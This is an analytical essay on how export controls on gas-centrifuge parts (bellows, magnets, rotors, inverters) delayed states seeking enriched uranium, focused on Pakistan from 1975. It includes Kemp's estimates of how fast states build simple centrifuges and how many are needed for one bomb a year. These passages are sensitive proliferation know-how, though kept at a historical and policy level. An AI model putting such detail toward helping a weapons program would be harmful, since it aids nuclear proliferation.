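# How long controls on centrifuge parts delay a state that is set on enriching uranium

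## Centrifuge parts and the controls on selling them

A gas centrifuge is a fast-spinning cylinder that separates the lighter isotope of uranium from the heavier one. Centrifuges now produce most reactor fuel, and the same machines can produce the explosive material for a nuclear weapon. Since the 1970s, the states that make centrifuges have tried to keep the technology from spreading, largely by refusing to sell other states the parts or the materials to make them. Pakistan and Iran, the main cases, both went on to enrich uranium.

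A state that is refused a centrifuge part may fail, wait or make the part itself. Pakistan and Iran both succeeded eventually, so refusals did not stop them, though they might stop another state. Their success does not show how long the refusals delayed them. Governments that now restrict sales of AI chips and chipmaking tools would like to know how much delay their own controls cause. For centrifuges, the effect of a refusal depends a good deal on which part the supplier withholds.

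### Enrichment and how to measure it

Natural uranium is about 99.3 percent uranium-238 and 0.7 percent uranium-235 (U-235), the isotope used in both reactors and bombs. Enrichment raises the share of U-235. Reactor fuel typically contains 3 to 5 percent U-235 and weapons-grade uranium about 90 percent, according to The Iran Primer's *Iran’s Centrifuges*, an online guide. The two isotopes behave alike chemically, so a plant has to separate them by their slight difference in weight.

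Wood, Glaser and Kemp (2008), in *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation*, explain how a centrifuge enriches uranium. Operators feed the uranium into the spinning tube as a gas, uranium hexafluoride. The spin presses the heavier molecules a little harder against the wall. A circulating flow then carries the lighter isotope toward the top and the heavier one toward the bottom, so slightly enriched product leaves by one outlet and slightly depleted waste by another. A single machine achieves too little to be useful, so plants connect centrifuges in cascades. Machines in series raise the enrichment level, and machines in parallel raise the quantity.

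Engineers count the effort in separative work units (SWU). For a given job the number of units is

ΔU = P·V(x_P) + W·V(x_W) − F·V(x_F), where V(x) = (2x − 1)·ln[x/(1 − x)].

P, W and F stand for the kilograms of product, waste and feed, and each x for the share of U-235 in that stream. By this formula, one kilogram of reactor fuel at 4 percent, with waste at 0.3 percent, takes about 5.3 SWU. Iran's basic machine, the IR-1, delivers roughly 0.8 SWU a year, so one IR-1 would need more than six years to make that kilogram. Programs therefore use thousands of machines (Iran was running about 7,000 IR-1s in late 2022), and a state that lacks one small part needs thousands of them, so smuggling in a few samples is not enough.

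### What the parts do

Designers get more output from a centrifuge by making it longer or spinning it faster. In theory, output rises in proportion to length and to the fourth power of the speed of the rotor wall. Wood and colleagues find that in practice it rises with something closer to the square of the speed, so spinning a machine a tenth faster raises its output by about a fifth.

The rotor is the spinning tube. Its top speed depends on how strong its material is for its weight, because the material has to withstand the force of its own spin. Builders have used aluminium, maraging steel (a very strong, export-controlled steel) and a composite of carbon fibre and resin. Carbon fibre is the strongest of these for its weight.

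Bellows are flexible joints between rotor tubes. A long rotor naturally bends and vibrates at certain speeds, and it must pass through them on its way to full speed without shaking itself apart. Bellows let it do so by damping the vibration. They have to flex and also survive spinning as fast as the tubes they connect, so builders make them, like the tubes, from maraging steel or carbon fibre.

A ring magnet holds the top of the rotor in place without touching it. Engineers on the Manhattan Project, the wartime American bomb program, never found a bearing that would last at the speeds a centrifuge rotor spins. After the war, Gernot Zippe, an Austrian prisoner of war working in the Soviet Union, introduced a reliable design that used a pivot and a magnetic bearing.

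The main component of the drive electronics is an inverter, also called a frequency converter, which supplies the centrifuge motor with alternating current at the high frequency it needs.

A part becomes a chokepoint when a program needs it, few suppliers make it and those suppliers can agree to withhold it. Bellows, magnets and composite rotors came closest to meeting these conditions. The Federation of American Scientists' *Engineering Considerations for Gas Centrifuges* says that a newcomer's own industry may be unable to produce strong, corrosion-resistant material for rotors and bellows, or magnets of uniform quality for the top bearing, and that supplier governments monitor their export. A composite rotor requires high-grade fibre and the equipment to wind it. Inverters were much harder to control because lifts and many other electrical machines use them, although only the high-frequency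 kind suits a centrifuge. Stewart's *Finally a functional regime* (2025), a history drawn from British archives, describes a list that officials in London drew up in 1978. It named five countries that they believed made suitable inverters, six more that they thought could, and a further group that could if they wished, which included Pakistan, the buyer they were trying to stop.

### Short machines and long ones

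A centrifuge with a short enough rotor doesn't need bellows, because the rotor reaches its working speed before the first speed at which it would bend. The Soviet-type centrifuge of the 1950s had a short rotor of this kind. Bukharin, writing on the Soviet enrichment industry, attributes the choice to Soviet factories' strength in making relatively simple and reliable items in large volume.

Centrifuges with short rotors have low output. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *Tracking the technology*, the early short machines of aluminium and steel at Urenco, the British, Dutch and German enrichment consortium, produced 1 SWU a year or less. By 2004 its long carbon-fibre machines were approaching 100 SWU a year. A state that builds short machines needs many more rotors, magnets and motors to produce the same quantity of enriched uranium, but an embargo on bellows, or on the steel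 for them, does not hinder it.

Pakistan and Iran instead started from copied designs. A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who worked for Urenco in the Netherlands in the 1970s, copied the company's designs, and Pakistan based its first two models, the P-1 and P-2, on them. Khan's network later sold the designs. Iran's IR-1 is based on the P-1 and has an aluminium rotor and maraging steel bellows. Its IR-2m is based on the P-2 and combines carbon fibre with maraging steel. Both countries started with a better machine than they could have designed unaided, but they needed many parts and materials that only a few foreign firms could supply.

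The main dispute in the literature is over how much weight to give these controls. Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, argues from the history of centrifuge programs, and from once-secret American and British studies, that nearly all states could build the basic centrifuge of the 1960s without foreign help or any material that suppliers could control. Albright, Stricker and Wood (2013), in *Future World of Illicit Nuclear Trade*, find that almost all of the roughly two dozen countries that sought nuclear weapons over fifty years, by any technical route, "depended importantly on foreign supplies". The two claims are compatible, because a state that could build centrifuges without foreign help may still import parts to save time. If so, a supplier's refusal delays the state by the extra time it needs to manage without the imports.

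### From secrecy to catch-all rules

Governments tried to block centrifuge sales before any list of controlled parts existed. In 1954 Brazil tried to buy three centrifuges from a firm in occupied West Germany. Burr (2015), in *The Gas Centrifuge Secret*, uses declassified files to show that the US State Department opposed the sale as "contrary to U.S. interests" and that the occupation authorities rejected it, even though the machines' capacity was so low that they would have needed many years to produce enough material for one bomb.

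By 1960 Zippe had repeated his Soviet work at the University of Virginia, which gave Washington more reason to worry. Analysts at Union Carbide, the contractor that ran the Oak Ridge laboratory, estimated that an industrial country such as Sweden could be producing weapon material with centrifuges in about five years. They estimated about six and a half years for a country such as Brazil and about eight for one such as Egypt, with outside help. During 1960 and 1961 the United States, Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands agreed to classify their centrifuge research. John McCone, who chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission, doubted that they could keep the secret forever but thought it "worth trying". British experts objected that enough information was already public for a state to build centrifuges that would be inefficient but still make weapon material.

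The United States guarded centrifuge information closely. In late 1966 only 495 Americans were cleared for it, while more than 500,000 were cleared for information on nuclear weapons. Khan got centrifuge information from the Netherlands less than a decade later.

Controls on equipment grew out of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. The treaty forbids its members to export equipment "especially designed or prepared" for making nuclear material unless the buyer accepts safeguards, the inspections by which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that nobody diverts the material to weapons. The treaty does not define the quoted phrase, so fifteen supplier states met in Vienna between 1971 and 1974, under the Swiss professor Claude Zangger, to agree on a definition. The result was called the "trigger list" because exporting a listed item triggers safeguards (Zangger Committee,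 *History*). Members could still sell listed items under safeguards, and the committee's decisions had no legal force of their own. Britain worked to keep the list as short as possible, according to the file summary in Nonpro Archive's *Pages 22-28 from FCO 96991* (2023). Members added detailed centrifuge entries only in February 1984 (NTI, *Zangger Committee (ZAC)*), when Pakistan had already been building centrifuges for years. In letters that the IAEA (1984) circulated, they gave "considerable changes in nuclear technology" as the reason for the additions.

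The United States convened a second body in response to India's nuclear test of May 1974, which used plutonium from a Canadian-supplied reactor. The Nuclear Suppliers Group first met in London in 1975 and, unlike the Zangger Committee, included France, which had not joined the treaty. Its guidelines, published in 1978, added a promise of restraint in selling enrichment technology. They did not cover dual-use goods, then called "grey areas", which have ordinary industrial uses as well as nuclear ones. Stewart shows that members knew of the gap. But France would not agree to sell only to states that put all their nuclear facilities under safeguards, and the Carter administration preferred to pursue its main worry, plutonium, in another forum. After September 1977 the full group did not meet again until March 1991. Pakistan did most of its buying in those years, and mostly bought dual-use goods.

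The group had only just resumed its meetings when inspectors in Iraq, after the Gulf War of 1991, uncovered a secret weapons program that had obtained centrifuge components from Western companies. Stewart quotes Carlton Thorne, who chaired the group's talks on dual-use goods, as crediting the war with much of the early agreement that followed. At Warsaw in 1992 the suppliers adopted a dual-use list, which had 67 categories according to NTI's *Nuclear Suppliers Group*. They also made safeguards on all of a buyer's nuclear activities a condition of nuclear supply. A buyer can still get around a list by ordering items that fall just outside it. The Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) at a Glance* records that in May 2004 members adopted a catch-all control, which lets a government block the sale of any item, listed or not, if it suspects the item is meant for a weapons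 program. UN Security Council Resolution 1540, passed the same year, required every state to have export controls. Wood and colleagues thought the resolution was important but hard to carry out in poor countries.

The group now has 48 member governments. It decides by consensus, its rules are not legally binding, and each government issues or refuses its own licences. According to Reitmann (2025), in *The Nuclear Suppliers Group*, members tell one another what they have refused to sell and to whom, and a government considering the same sale consults the one that refused, so that a buyer cannot simply try the next country. Members share less of this information than they used to, because several now regard each other as rivals. The group's experts also discuss removing items from the lists once they have become too common to control. These discussions are likely to become more frequent. Acton,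 in *On the Regulation of Dual-Use Nuclear Technology*, cites an estimate that 110 states can make items on the dual-use list.

### Four things a refusal can do

A refusal to sell parts can deny a state the capability to enrich uranium, delay it, raise its cost, lower its quality, or alert others that a program exists. Each of these effects leaves different evidence.

Denial means that the state never gets the capability. The evidence would be a program that ended without a working cascade, together with documents or testimony attributing the failure to the missing part. The ending alone is weak evidence because programs also end for other reasons, including diplomacy and war. Kemp, who once advised the US State Department on nonproliferation, told MIT News in *3 Questions* that Libya, and possibly Iraq, seem to have been limited by their own political and bureaucratic institutions. He added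 that technical barriers can make such weaknesses worse, so the two causes are hard to separate even in a program that failed.

A control delays a state if the state gets the capability later than it would have without the control. Nobody can observe when the state would otherwise have got it, so every figure for delay rests on someone's estimate of that date. The most useful evidence is a dated record showing that everything else was ready and the program was stopped only because it lacked the part. If a refusal holds up the bellows for three years but the plant that makes the uranium gas takes four, the refusal has not delayed the program. Acton judges that the stricter controls after 1991 "almost certainly helped to slow" the secret programs discovered since, which is plausible, but he doesn't estimate by how many years.

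Invoices can show the higher cost of parts through prices far above the market rate, middlemen's fees, and repeat orders for shipments that never arrived. Signs of worse machines include low output per centrifuge, frequent breakage, and redesigns around whatever material the state could get. Iran at first claimed 2 to 3 SWU a year for the IR-1 but got about 0.8. The Iran Primer notes that the parts Iran later made for itself may be of lower quality than imports, but the whole shortfall can't be attributed to export controls because the design was old and the builders were new to it. Poor machines can delay a state because if its centrifuges do half the work, it must build twice as many, which a rich or patient state may simply do.

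Albright and colleagues recommend that governments keep watch lists of key goods for early warning, because an odd combination of orders can reveal a hidden program. Evidence that a control gave early warning would be a dated record of a government learning about a program from an order. Watching orders works only while the buyer still needs to purchase parts. Indigenous production, the making of parts at home, ends those orders, and a supplier who refuses too openly may hasten it.

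A warning also doesn't slow anything until somebody acts on it. Stewart reports that Britain knew as early as 1976 that Pakistan might be seeking inverters, and that British officials worked out from those purchases that Pakistan was pursuing centrifuges. But they had no working forum for raising the matter with other suppliers, and the trade department worried about harm to ordinary exports. In October 1978, a trade official still recorded misgivings when he accepted that inverters would need a licence, and Pakistan had working centrifuges that year.

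## States that built centrifuges without foreign help

Estimating how long a refusal of parts delays a state requires knowing how long the state would take to build centrifuges by itself. The best evidence comes from Kemp, whose 2014 article compared the histories of twenty national centrifuge programs. He also presented the survey that year in a chapter of Sokolski's *Moving Beyond Pretense*, published by the US Army War College. He drew on once-secret government studies and, he told MIT News, on interviews with technical directors from nearly a dozen countries, including Pakistan and Iran. The interviews fill gaps in a thin written record, though a retired director may remember the work as faster and more independent than it was.

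Seventeen of the twenty countries began with small, simple centrifuges that export controls do not effectively cover. Without foreign help, fourteen of these countries improved their machines enough to use them for making weapons. Programs with known dates took an average of 25 months, give or take 11, to get a basic centrifuge ready for mass production.

Kemp uses "foreign assistance" in a narrow sense. Almost all the later programs started from the same foreign source, reports that Zippe wrote at the University of Virginia and that the US government released between 1958 and 1960. New programs followed in Israel, France, China, Australia, Sweden, Italy, India, Japan and Brazil. Kemp also treats the British program as independent, even though Washington gave the technology to the British government in 1960. His figures therefore describe how fast a state can work without foreign parts or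 engineers when the outline of a proven design is already in print. They are a fair baseline for an embargo on parts, but little help in estimating how long a state would need if the information were secret too.

### The American, British and Australian programs

The American program was close to a deliberate test of how easily other countries could build centrifuges. In 1960 the Atomic Energy Commission had Union Carbide develop a fast centrifuge and connect several in a cascade, mainly to learn how the technology would affect proliferation and the cost of enrichment. A team of no more than 15 people learned within 15 months to make every component in-house, and ran a cascade at 80 percent efficiency, according to the National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk* (2012), which draws on an earlier history by Kemp.

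Kemp stresses that these engineers had modest educations, essentially no prior knowledge of centrifuges, and metalworking equipment like that of a college machine shop today. But they had Zippe's design to work from. They also worked for the company that ran the American enrichment plant at Oak Ridge, so they presumably had no trouble getting uranium gas for their tests. A new program elsewhere might first have to build a plant to make the gas.

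The British program also started in 1960, had no more than 15 technical staff and took about 15 months to develop a design that could be mass-produced. For its first pilot plant it hired unskilled workers ("milkmen", in Kemp's account) to make centrifuge parts on an assembly line, so it no longer depended on scarce skills once the engineers had settled the design.

Australia's program, which began in 1965, was the slowest independent effort on record, taking almost six years to build a working cascade from nothing. It was also the smallest, with three people at the start and never more than six. Three to six people working for six years amount to 18 to 36 person-years, while 15 people working for 15 months amount to about 19. The Australians may therefore have done little more work in total than the Americans or the British, and they were probably slow more because their team was small than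 because they lacked any part or skill. If so, a government in a hurry can save some time by hiring more engineers.

### What Union Carbide's engineers expected

Before that American team built anything, other Union Carbide engineers tried to forecast how other countries would fare. Levin, Hatch and Von Halle (1960), in *Production of Enriched Uranium for Nuclear Weapons*, made the estimates for Sweden, Brazil and Egypt that worried officials in Washington that year. The Atomic Energy Commission asked for the information in letters of 15 and 19 February, and the company issued the report on 26 February. In the covering letter, a Union Carbide manager disclaimed any "special qualifications" for converting American requirements into foreign ones.

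The engineers estimated that the United States would need four years to produce a weapon this way. That covered a plant to make the uranium gas, the centrifuge plant, and a workshop to turn the enriched product into metal parts. They then lengthened the time for each country by a factor based on its consumption of steel and electricity relative to America's. The forecast therefore reflected a country's general industrial strength, but not the skill of its engineers or the number its government would assign. The engineers also assumed that a country would, if necessary, buy one working centrifuge and copy it. As far as they knew, nobody had yet run even two centrifuges connected together.

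Levin, Powers and Von Halle revised the forecast in *Nth Power Evaluation* (1964), using the results of the American program. The "Nth power" meant whichever country got the bomb next. This time they made separate estimates for countries that knew the details of American work and countries that did not. The commission sent the White House a summary in 1965, and the National Security Archive gives the summary's figures.

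| Type of country, with examples | 1960 forecast | 1964 forecast, knowing American work | 1964 forecast, not knowing it | Needed from abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly industrial (West Germany, Sweden) | 5 years | 5 years | 8 years | Nothing |
| Some industry (Brazil, Israel) | 6.5 years | about 7 years | about 9 years | Some parts and equipment |
| Little industry (Egypt) | 8 years | about 9 years | Could not do it | Probably whole centrifuges, and technical advisers |

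The two 1964 columns differ by three years for a country like Sweden and by two for a country like Brazil. These differences are estimates from the time of how long secrecy could delay a country. They are roughly in line with Kemp's average of 25 months for developing a centrifuge, work that a country with access to American results could largely skip.

The two forecasts support Kemp on industrial countries but count against him on countries with little industry, which the engineers expected to depend on foreign suppliers for nearly everything. Levin and colleagues called export controls on advanced centrifuges and critical components "highly desirable". The 1965 summary put Pakistan in the lowest group, with Egypt and Peru.

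The 1964 study also contradicts Kemp on the machine itself. It includes Zippe's original centrifuge only for comparison and does not treat it as feasible, even for a plant that would supply about one bomb a year. That judgment now looks too pessimistic, because the Soviet Union had opened a plant of simple centrifuges in 1957. American intelligence did not learn of the plant until Russia disclosed it 34 years later. But the Soviet Union could make centrifuges in enormous numbers, so its success does not prove that a small country could do the same.

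### Why controls miss the simple machine

Kemp concludes that controls on parts cannot stop a state that is content with the simple centrifuge. Export control lists cover specialised goods, and the simple machine, which has no bellows, needs few of them. Suppliers control ready-made rotors and the electrical drives that run centrifuges, but Kemp thinks most states could make suitable rotors themselves and find alternatives to the drives.

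A catch-all control could in principle reach the ordinary goods that remain, but only if someone has noticed the program and most supplier states agree that its purpose is a weapon. Kemp doubts that either will happen in time. A centrifuge plant is small, uses little power, and gives off none of the heat that makes a reactor detectable. After China's first nuclear test in 1964, American analysts stated firmly that China had no centrifuge technology, while Chinese engineers were already working on their second generation of machines. Even a government that admits to having a centrifuge plant can say that it is for reactor fuel.

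Kemp does not want to abolish the controls. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014), a news report on his article, notes that he considers them useful against higher-performance centrifuges and other routes to a bomb. In a sympathetic review, *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, Britain's former ambassador to the IAEA, Jenkins, writes that Kemp accepts that controls make the work harder, because they force states to develop the technology themselves and spend time troubleshooting.

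That concession matters more for the length of a delay than for Kemp's argument, which is mainly about denial. If a state that cannot import parts needs about two years to develop a simple centrifuge, an embargo can delay it by roughly that long at the design stage, provided it chooses the simple machine at once. But a state may not do so. Kemp believes that the drawings Khan stole slowed Pakistan down by committing it to a harder design.

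### How far the average can be trusted

Kemp's figure of 25 months covers only the time needed to reach a design. A state that wants a bomb must then build thousands of centrifuges and a plant to run them in, which Kemp considers a larger job but a technically easier one. He calculates that about 5,000 simple centrifuges would produce enough material for one bomb a year, and that an assembly line with 15 to 30 workers could make them in a year at 20 machines a day. Based on a German firm's 1959 quote, he estimates that the centrifuges would cost under $10 million in 2012 money, though he expects the building, piping and control systems to cost more than the machines. He does not cite a program that kept to such a schedule. Several countries in the survey, including Australia, Sweden and Italy, never enriched uranium on an industrial scale, so only engineers' judgement supports the claim that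 their designs were ready for mass production. The 1964 forecast of eight years for an industrial country starting without American knowledge is probably a better guide to the whole job, although it was made with more advanced machines in mind.

The 11-month spread around the average is also hard to interpret. If it is a standard deviation, the calculation can hardly include the almost six years that Australia's program took, because in so small a group a single value that far from the mean would push the spread above 11 months. Kemp may have left Australia out, or he may have used a shorter time for it, since the six years run to a working cascade and the average only to a design. Programs without known dates are also missing, and they may well have been slower, because projects that drift for years often have no clear beginning or end.

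The counts also vary a little and some cases are debatable, but this doesn't change the broad result. Jenkins gives thirteen unaided countries and Kemp gives fourteen in his chapter, while Kemp told MIT News that he had studied 21 programs. Kemp says that German engineers appear to have helped Brazil, for example, but also that Brazil had its own program before any help arrived.

A more serious difficulty is that most of the unaided countries were rich. Kemp's list of twenty includes six countries whose programs are best known for their foreign suppliers or advisers: Pakistan, Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea and South Africa. The other fourteen are presumably the ones he counts as unaided. Ten were industrial powers or wealthy industrial democracies: the Soviet Union, the United States, Britain, West Germany, the Netherlands, France, Italy, Sweden, Japan and Australia. The other four, China,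 India, Israel and Brazil, all had substantial scientific establishments. None of the fourteen is among the countries that Union Carbide gave as examples of its lowest group.

Kemp is extrapolating from stronger states to weaker ones when he says that nearly all states could build the simple centrifuge. The extrapolation is reasonable, because most of the programs date from the 1960s and 1970s, and engineers today have better machine tools, desktop computers and far more published research. In a passage quoted by Nextgov, he says the technology has "remained static" while the capabilities of states have grown. Many countries that Union Carbide would once have placed in its middle or lowest group now have more industry than Sweden had in 1960. But there is almost no direct test of his argument in the record, because the weaker states that tried to build centrifuges generally took foreign help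 when they could get it.

Montgomery, in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies*, is more sceptical about how easily states absorb such technology. He emphasises tacit knowledge, which engineers gain through practice and cannot write down, and argues that a country without enough trained people and supporting industries may gain little from a design. He also observes that the states that seek foreign help are often the least able to use it. Comparing aided programs with unaided ones is therefore risky. If aided programs were slower, that may be because weaker states asked for help rather than because the help was bad.

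Kemp's sample may also omit failed programs that left no record. He warns other scholars against drawing lessons only from the latest cases of proliferation, but his own sample consists mostly of countries that ended up with centrifuges. A few engineers could have worked on a rotor for four years in the 1970s, failed and gone back to other jobs without leaving anything for a historian to find. Counting such failures would not change the 25-month figure, which measures how long success took, but it would lower the estimated chance that the next state to try succeeds at all, by an amount nobody knows.

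Kemp allows for failures like Libya's, where a state's own institutions are the obstacle. He told MIT News that a state "must know how to run a research and development program", but he expects this to remain a barrier for only a small subset of future proliferators. Montgomery gives a reason to think the subset may be larger. Citing other political scientists, he writes that, military regimes aside, governments built around a single ruler seem to pursue nuclear weapons more often than others, and to succeed less often, because they are badly run. If he is right, the states most likely to want a bomb are also among the least likely to match the 25-month average, and an embargo on parts could delay them much longer than it would have delayed Sweden.

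## Pakistan from 1975: buying parts, then making them

In 1965 American officials put Pakistan among the countries that would probably need whole centrifuges and technical advisers from abroad. By 1983 it had enough highly enriched uranium (uranium with more than 20 percent U-235) for a bomb. It used stolen drawings, foreign parts and help from some European engineers. Suppliers began to refuse it parts only when the program was well under way, so its progress before and after the refusals can be compared. However, other difficulties also slowed the program in the later years.

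### From Khan's return to the 1998 tests

After India defeated Pakistan in 1971, President Zulfikar Ali Bhutto secretly decided to seek nuclear weapons. He first tried to buy a French plant for extracting plutonium from used reactor fuel, according to the National Security Archive's *The United States and Pakistan's Quest for the Bomb* (2010), a collection of declassified papers with commentary.

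Khan offered a second route. He had worked since 1972 for a Dutch firm that helped Urenco develop centrifuges. According to the Acronym Institute, a disarmament group, he wrote to Bhutto in 1974, the year of India's first nuclear test, that he was willing to come home and work for Pakistan. His employers let him take documents home to translate. *Part 1* (2021), an account of the affair based on archive papers, records that he was removed from the centrifuge project in 1975 because of security worries.

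Koch and Topping (1997) write in *Pakistan's Nuclear Weapons Program* that Khan fled to Pakistan in 1975, but the Acronym Institute says he left Urenco in 1976. He took centrifuge designs and, "perhaps more importantly" in the institute's view, a list of 100 companies that supplied parts and materials.

Pakistan already had a centrifuge project. In *Pakistan's Pathway to the Bomb*, Ahmed reproduces a June 1976 letter in which Khan described the state of the project, a month before he took it over. The same year, Khan took charge of the Engineering Research Laboratories at Kahuta, near Islamabad. The Nuclear Museum, an American history site, describes the laboratory as mostly independent of the country's atomic energy commission.

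Pakistan's centrifuges were working in 1978, according to Stewart's history of British policy, so laboratory-scale enrichment presumably began about then. The start of production is harder to date. Koch and Topping say the Kahuta laboratory began operating in 1984, but the National Security Archive says Pakistan had enough highly enriched uranium for a weapon by 1983, in which case it must have made its first weapons-grade uranium that year or a little earlier. The two dates conflict unless Koch and Topping mean the finished plant. That is possible, because Khan was still installing his first P-1 machines at Kahuta in about 1982, according to Albright, Burkhard and Pabian in *Pakistan's Growing Uranium Enrichment Program*.

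Pakistan also needed a bomb design that worked. Engineers can check one with a "cold test", which sets off a device's conventional explosives without causing a nuclear explosion. The National Security Archive puts Pakistan's cold tests in the two years after 1983, and Koch and Topping put them in 1986. Pakistan therefore had a usable design by the mid-1980s, but it didn't explode a nuclear device until May 1998, two weeks after India tested its own. The timing of the 1998 tests reflects politics more than engineering, so the dates from the early 1980s are better evidence of how long the work took.

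### What suppliers refused, and what Pakistan did next

Much of what historians know about the refusals comes from a once-secret memo, *Report on Diplomatic Actions Taken Concerning Foreign, Nuclear-Related Supplies to Pakistan* (Williamson, 1981). In it, an official of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency reviewed three years of American efforts to stop sales to Pakistan.

Inverters were the first centrifuge parts that a supplier is known to have withheld. British officials acted too late to stop Pakistan from getting some, and its engineers soon learned to copy and make them, according to the National Security Archive. Britain announced a ban on exporting inverters in November 1978 and asked other suppliers to follow, according to a second National Security Archive collection (2011). Spain was eager to help, while Sweden worried about how to control goods that were on no agreed list.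 A West German diplomat called his country's controls "more than adequate", although Pakistan had already bought a good deal of dual-use equipment there. West Germany took further steps on inverters after the United States approached it several times during 1979, but by then Pakistan may have had little need to import them.

The refusal of bellows did more damage. According to Williamson, the United States gave France information between February and April 1979 that let the French government stop a firm from shipping 9,000 of the 10,000 bellows Pakistan had ordered. The other 1,000 got through. Each P-1 needs several, so these would have equipped a few hundred machines, enough for a pilot plant but far short of the thousands a weapons program needs. Pakistan must have made the missing bellows or found another seller, because Koch and Topping cite an estimate of 3,000 centrifuges running at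 Kahuta by the mid-1990s.

Pakistan also changed its centrifuge design. The P-2 needs fewer bellows than the P-1, but its rotor is made of maraging steel instead of aluminium. Albright and colleagues cite a plan from June 1982 that called mostly for P-2s, and Pakistan installed them in the late 1980s and the 1990s. The French refusal may have hastened the change. But the P-2 produces more than the P-1, and Khan had stolen the German design it is based on, so Pakistan would probably have switched anyway.

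The switch made Pakistan more dependent on maraging steel. Arms Control Wonk (2007), a blog on nuclear policy, notes that Pakistan kept using this steel for its later rotors rather than moving to carbon fibre. It cites the journalist Mark Hibbs, whose sources told him that "procurement breakthroughs" partly explained how Pakistan got the stronger steel needed for one of its newest models. The program was apparently still buying its best steel some thirty years after Khan's return.

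Switzerland blocked Pakistan's purchase of about 6,500 rotors. By August 1981, after an American warning, the Swiss government had seized the first 500 or so, which were ready for shipment. If these were complete rotors, Pakistan was planning a plant about twice the size of the one it was running in the mid-1990s, and the seizure may have limited the program's size as well as slowing it. Pakistan seems to have made rotors itself later. Albright and colleagues credit Kahuta with extensive experience in manufacturing centrifuges, and describe a video the laboratory made in 2000 that shows thousands of machines in one hall.

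Williamson lists no blocked sale of magnets. In 1995, almost twenty years after Khan took over the project, a Chinese state company sold his laboratory about 5,000 ring magnets. The sale alone does not show whether Pakistan still could not make enough magnets of the quality it needed, or could make them but found it easier to buy them.

Two years after that sale, Koch and Topping wrote that the laboratory had "some ability" to produce centrifuge components, although it had imported much of its equipment. Pakistan had quickly learned to make inverters, which many countries could make. It took longer to stop relying on foreign steel and magnets, which fewer countries could supply. This is roughly consistent with some parts being much better chokepoints than others.

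### What Washington expected the refusals to do

American intelligence discovered the centrifuge program late because it had assumed that Pakistan would use plutonium. Its forecasts changed a good deal over seven years. The estimate for 1981 in the table comes from the Wilson Center's *New Documents Spotlight Reagan-era Tensions over Pakistani Nuclear Program*, and the others come from the National Security Archive.

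| Date of estimate | What analysts expected |
|---|---|
| August 1974 | No weapons before 1980, and then only with "extensive foreign assistance" |
| December 1975 | A plutonium weapon as early as 1978, if Pakistan had a plant to extract the plutonium |
| April 1978 | Even a very crude device "probably many years away" |
| January 1979 | A centrifuge plant producing enriched uranium, possibly by 1982 |
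| March 1979 | Enough highly enriched uranium for a test by 1983, though more likely by 1984 |
| Early summer 1981 | A workable device probably possible already, but too little material for a test until 1983 |

In its April 1978 study, the CIA did not consider enrichment. A pattern of purchases, noticed by British customs officials, revealed the program that year. *Maintain Impediments*, a paper on the Carter administration's response, describes how Washington learned first about the purchases, then about the plant at Kahuta, and eventually about Khan's role.

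In September 1978 the State Department prepared to tell Congress that Pakistan faced "enormous" problems in developing centrifuges and that suppliers acting together could restrict its purchases. Four months later an intelligence report concluded that Pakistan had probably acquired all the critical designs and expertise, and that suppliers' controls could only "marginally complicate" the program. Arthur Hummel, the American ambassador in Islamabad, wrote in March 1979 that such controls would only "buy time". By then hardly anyone in these papers expected the controls to stop Pakistan, but officials still hoped to delay the program and raise its cost.

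The United States cut off aid in April 1979, and by August 1981 it had made some 300 formal requests to other governments, mostly in Western Europe. Most requests concerned goods that those governments had no clear obligation to control. According to Williamson, Pakistan was short of skilled engineers and managers, so Washington wanted to keep it from drawing on the industries of more advanced countries. Making parts at home would tie up the few skilled people Pakistan had, so American officials saw home production as a way to slow the program, at least in the short run.

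Williamson judged the effort "relatively successful" by that standard. Pakistan had run into serious design and manufacturing problems and was paying substantially more for critical components. Its enrichment program was "approximately two years" late. He thought the controls had hindered the plant that made the uranium gas much less.

Other governments were less committed. Gerard Smith, Carter's envoy on nonproliferation, toured Western Europe in November 1979 and found "little enthusiasm" for a tougher line. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan that December, Washington wanted Pakistan's help. It eased its direct pressure on the nuclear program but kept asking suppliers to block particular sales. A State Department official compiled summaries of such requests from 1981 and 1982, under the Reagan administration (Jones 1982).

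The forecasts give little support for a delay of two years. In March 1979 analysts thought that Pakistan might have enough highly enriched uranium for a test by 1983, and more probably by 1984. Intelligence officials had said in January that export controls would make only a marginal difference, so this was close to a forecast of the program without them. Pakistan met the earlier date despite several hundred American requests. If the refusals delayed it by two years, it would otherwise have had the material in about 1981, before the earliest date in the forecast.

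That is possible, because the forecast is a poor baseline for measuring the delay. The analysts who made it had overlooked the whole centrifuge program a year before. It is also uncertain when Pakistan succeeded. If Kahuta began production only in 1984, as one reading of Koch and Topping suggests, Pakistan missed the 1983 forecast by at least a year. That uncertainty is nearly as large as the delay in question.

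### Where the time went

Pakistan had enough material for a bomb about seven years after Khan took over the project in 1976. It had working centrifuges after about two years, close to the 25-month average for independent programs, although a working machine is not necessarily ready for mass production. It spent the other five years building centrifuges in large numbers and getting them to run together. Any large delay probably occurred in those five years.

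American officials who took part in the campaign say that the refusals slowed Pakistan down. Hibbs (2008), in *Pakistan's Bomb*, quotes an unnamed former official as admitting that the campaign had only made the program slower and more expensive. The timing supports the officials' claim, since France and Switzerland stopped their shipments between 1979 and 1981, just when Pakistan needed parts by the thousand.

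A shortage of uranium gas is also less likely to have delayed Pakistan. Unredacted's *The China-Pakistan Nuclear Connection Revealed* (2009) reports that China supplied the gas in return for Pakistani help with China's enrichment program, under an arrangement that grew out of talks in September 1976. If Pakistan could run its centrifuges on Chinese gas, it did not have to wait for its own gas plant, and a missing centrifuge part was more likely to delay the whole program.

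The two-year figure deserves less trust than the account of the refusals. Williamson worked for the agency that had initiated nearly all the American requests, so he was assessing his own colleagues' work. He does not explain how he or anyone else calculated the delay. He writes that the refusals had set back the program's "schedule", which suggests he was comparing Pakistan's progress with its own plans. Ambitious engineering projects often fall behind schedule even when they can buy everything they need.

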